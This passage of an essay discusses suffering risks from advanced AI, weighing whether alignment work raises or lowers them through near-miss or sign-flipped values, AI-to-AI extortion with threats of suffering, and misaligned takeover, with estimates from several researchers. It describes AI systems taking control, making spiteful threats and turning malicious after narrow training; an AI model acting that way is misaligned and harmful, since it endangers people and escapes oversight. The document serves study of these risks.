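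He admits that this is a toy example and that engineers could guard against it, for example by having independent teams specify the AI's values. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A gibberish reply would have been safer. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar mistake in AI research, where OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise them.

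In Tomasik's other example, the AI's values aren't reversed. People ask it to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or other mental illnesses. He expects much less suffering per mind than if the AI were trying to cause it, but the universe would still be full of such minds.

Near-miss risk is highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research. With none, Tomasik expects AI systems to resemble paperclip maximisers, which are too far from human values for a near miss. Perfect research would also leave no near misses. Whether more research increases the risk therefore depends on whether the peak has passed. If Byrnes is right that even obvious techniques will produce AI systems with goals loosely related to human ones, alignment research starts from systems already closer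 to human values than paperclip maximisers are.

Among the four futures, misaligned control includes a takeover by an AI with slightly wrong values. Alignment work could therefore reduce the chance of misaligned control from 50% to 35% and still increase the expected suffering from it, if such near misses made the average outcome under misaligned control more than 43% worse.

Tomasik also explains why people who want to prevent suffering might have more to fear from reversed values than people who want to create something. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas an AI with its values reversed would create as much as possible, so a chance of reversal above one in a million would outweigh the benefit. If the AI's only goal were to make paperclips, reversing it would eliminate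 few paperclips, because the future would contain few by default.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no firm opinion on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good in practice. The calculation assumes that nobody would notice the reversal in time and that the AI would then take control of everything. Today's language models can become malicious after narrow training on bad behaviour, which is a more realistic way for values to go wrong than a stray minus sign. But those models behave badly only some of the time and don't try to maximise suffering.

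He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other outcomes overall. An AI that misunderstood happiness might still avoid causing the worst forms of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate them if doing so was useful. Some nearly aligned AIs might have such a distorted idea of sentience that they would create far fewer sentient minds than an aligned AI would.

### What a compassionate system can prevent

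An AI that is averse to suffering would also try to prevent it, including suffering that has nothing to do with threats. Suppose an indifferent rival can save 2 units of energy by running its factories with minds that suffer, and a compassionate system would give up 20 units to stop this. If the compassionate system gives the rival 5 units to use minds that can't suffer, the rival is 3 units better off and the compassionate system gains the equivalent of 15. No system would make that offer if all of them were indifferent.

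The rival might then plan to use suffering minds just to get the compensation. Baumann distinguishes trade from extortion by what would have happened by default, which the compassionate system might not be able to find out. It could still insist on evidence that using those minds would have saved the rival energy.

A compassionate system would also have a reason to deter threats against people who can't defend themselves. If a rival threatened to torture bystanders, a compassionate system might retaliate against the rival's property even if it wanted nothing from the bystanders. An indifferent system would care about the threat only if the rival stood to gain power by it.

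Compassion can also give both sides more reason to avoid a breakdown. In the energy example, a breakdown leaves two indifferent systems with 5 units each instead of 50, a loss of 45. If B would give up 80 units to prevent suffering, each system loses 70 in a breakdown. Making a breakdown one percentage point less likely is then worth 0.7 units to each system instead of 0.45, so both should be willing to put more resources into inspections or fallback procedures. This helps less if they bound themselves to incompatible demands before the talks began.

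One participant in an online discussion of s-risks asked whether civilisations that hate suffering increase s-risk by giving others a reason to threaten it, or reduce s-risk by using their influence to prevent suffering. He guessed that mature civilisations reduce it, because immature ones probably provide much of the incentive for threats while having almost no influence, and mature ones add little to that incentive. He said he hadn't thought much about the issue. His guess also depends on mature civilisations being good at refusing extortion, since their stronger concern for suffering would otherwise make them better targets.

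He thought the best direct way to reduce s-risks was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but that alignment was more urgent. An aligned system could help people work out how to handle threats later. If alignment failed, the future might be stuck with whatever approach to bargaining its AI systems happened to have.

### Estimates of likelihood

Estimates of the likelihood of astronomical suffering vary widely. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that risks of such suffering (s-risks) are about as severe and as probable as risks of human extinction, and that a superintelligent AI could either cause this suffering or help prevent it. Sotala said on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* that some colleagues thought extreme suffering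 might be even more probable than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions.

In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk judges the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, because there is no direct evidence for them and most intelligent agents have reason to shape the future around goals other than increasing suffering.

The participant who asked about civilisations guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that efforts to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. Someone who accepted both guesses would prioritise s-risks over extinction only if they considered them more than 1,000 times as bad. Of the specific scenarios discussed, he thought only conflict made much sense as a reason for someone to deliberately maximise suffering.

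Opinions also differ on whether misalignment makes s-risks more likely. In another online exchange, one participant put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at about 50% but wasn't sure that misalignment raised s-risk. He thought training put much less pressure on AI systems to become spiteful than evolution had put on humans. A second participant objected that a misaligned AI at war with humanity might commit itself to spiteful threats, which seemed a substantial source of s-risk. This could happen even if no AI system cared about suffering, because the humans would.

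Gloor knew of no principled way to assign probabilities to the bad futures. He thought very good futures were a lot more likely than very bad ones because people will try to bring about the good ones, whereas the very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. This argument is less reassuring about extortion than about accidents, because a threatener deliberately picks an outcome its target hates.

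None of these estimates covers how often rivals would carry out threats of suffering if at least one of them cared about it. That frequency determines *m*.

### Doing both kinds of work

The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes in its guide that alignment work is "unlikely" to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, meaning that it is unlikely to help across a wide range of assumptions. Alignment work could still help on average, and the Center gives several reasons in favour of it. An uncontrolled AI might run huge numbers of suffering programs to make and carry out its plans, and might be especially willing to start conflicts. Solving alignment would also leave people better able to think carefully before settling space.

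The Center gives three reasons for doubt. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without doing much about its suffering, malevolent people could use alignment techniques to control a powerful AI, and better alignment could produce more near misses. The Center does not list extortion of aligned systems as a reason. It considers research on cooperation between AI systems arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks, and does such research itself.

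In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran similarly argue that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in practices such as factory farming, and wouldn't amount to "genuine moral alignment". They also warn that misaligned AI might inflict suffering to enforce compliance or deter opponents, and that AI aligned with flawed values might create digital suffering as a strategy in conflict. In the second case, the aligned system would be making the threats, the reverse of the usual extortion scenario. People have often used torture this way, so an AI that copied human values faithfully might do it too.

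*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also lists more intense conflict among the ways AI could increase suffering, and says the subject has received comparatively little attention in governance. Both proposals are mainly about which values and policies should guide AI, and neither treats concern for suffering as a weakness to remove.

Gloor argues that whether alignment research increases or reduces s-risks overall isn't the most important question. AI companies would keep trying to align their systems even if every researcher worried about s-risks stopped, so one researcher's decision to stop might change little. Because the direction of the effect is so uncertain, he expects alignment research to affect s-risks less than work aimed directly at them. Uncertainty about direction lowers the average effect, but the actual effect could still be large. He concludes that people concerned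 about the long-term future should support a combination of projects that makes alignment more likely and reduces s-risks overall.

Alignment researchers are well placed to do the second part, he thinks, because they understand best how advanced AI systems are likely to work. He suggests that they could:

- keep AI designs far from goals whose failure would be worse than extinction, as Yudkowsky recommends
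- train early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences
- prevent AI systems from developing malevolent or antisocial instincts
- avoid building powerful systems that don't share human values and have little to lose
- encourage a transition to advanced AI in which the leading systems are more alike and coordinate better

The last suggestion would help most if the systems were alike in caring about suffering, because equally indifferent ones could still threaten people.

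A system with little to lose is dangerous because it risks little by making a threat. In the energy example, if A had only 5 units instead of 40 to fall back on, it could spend all 5 on a threat of suffering and end up with nothing if talks failed. Leaving it some secure resources would give it more to protect, but would also strengthen its bargaining position.

Gloor points out that people who expect alignment to fail can still work on s-risks by influencing which kind of misaligned system developers end up with. He acknowledges that it may be too early to know what the first very powerful systems will look like, and that if so, researchers would do better to design safeguards later, when they can study the systems themselves.
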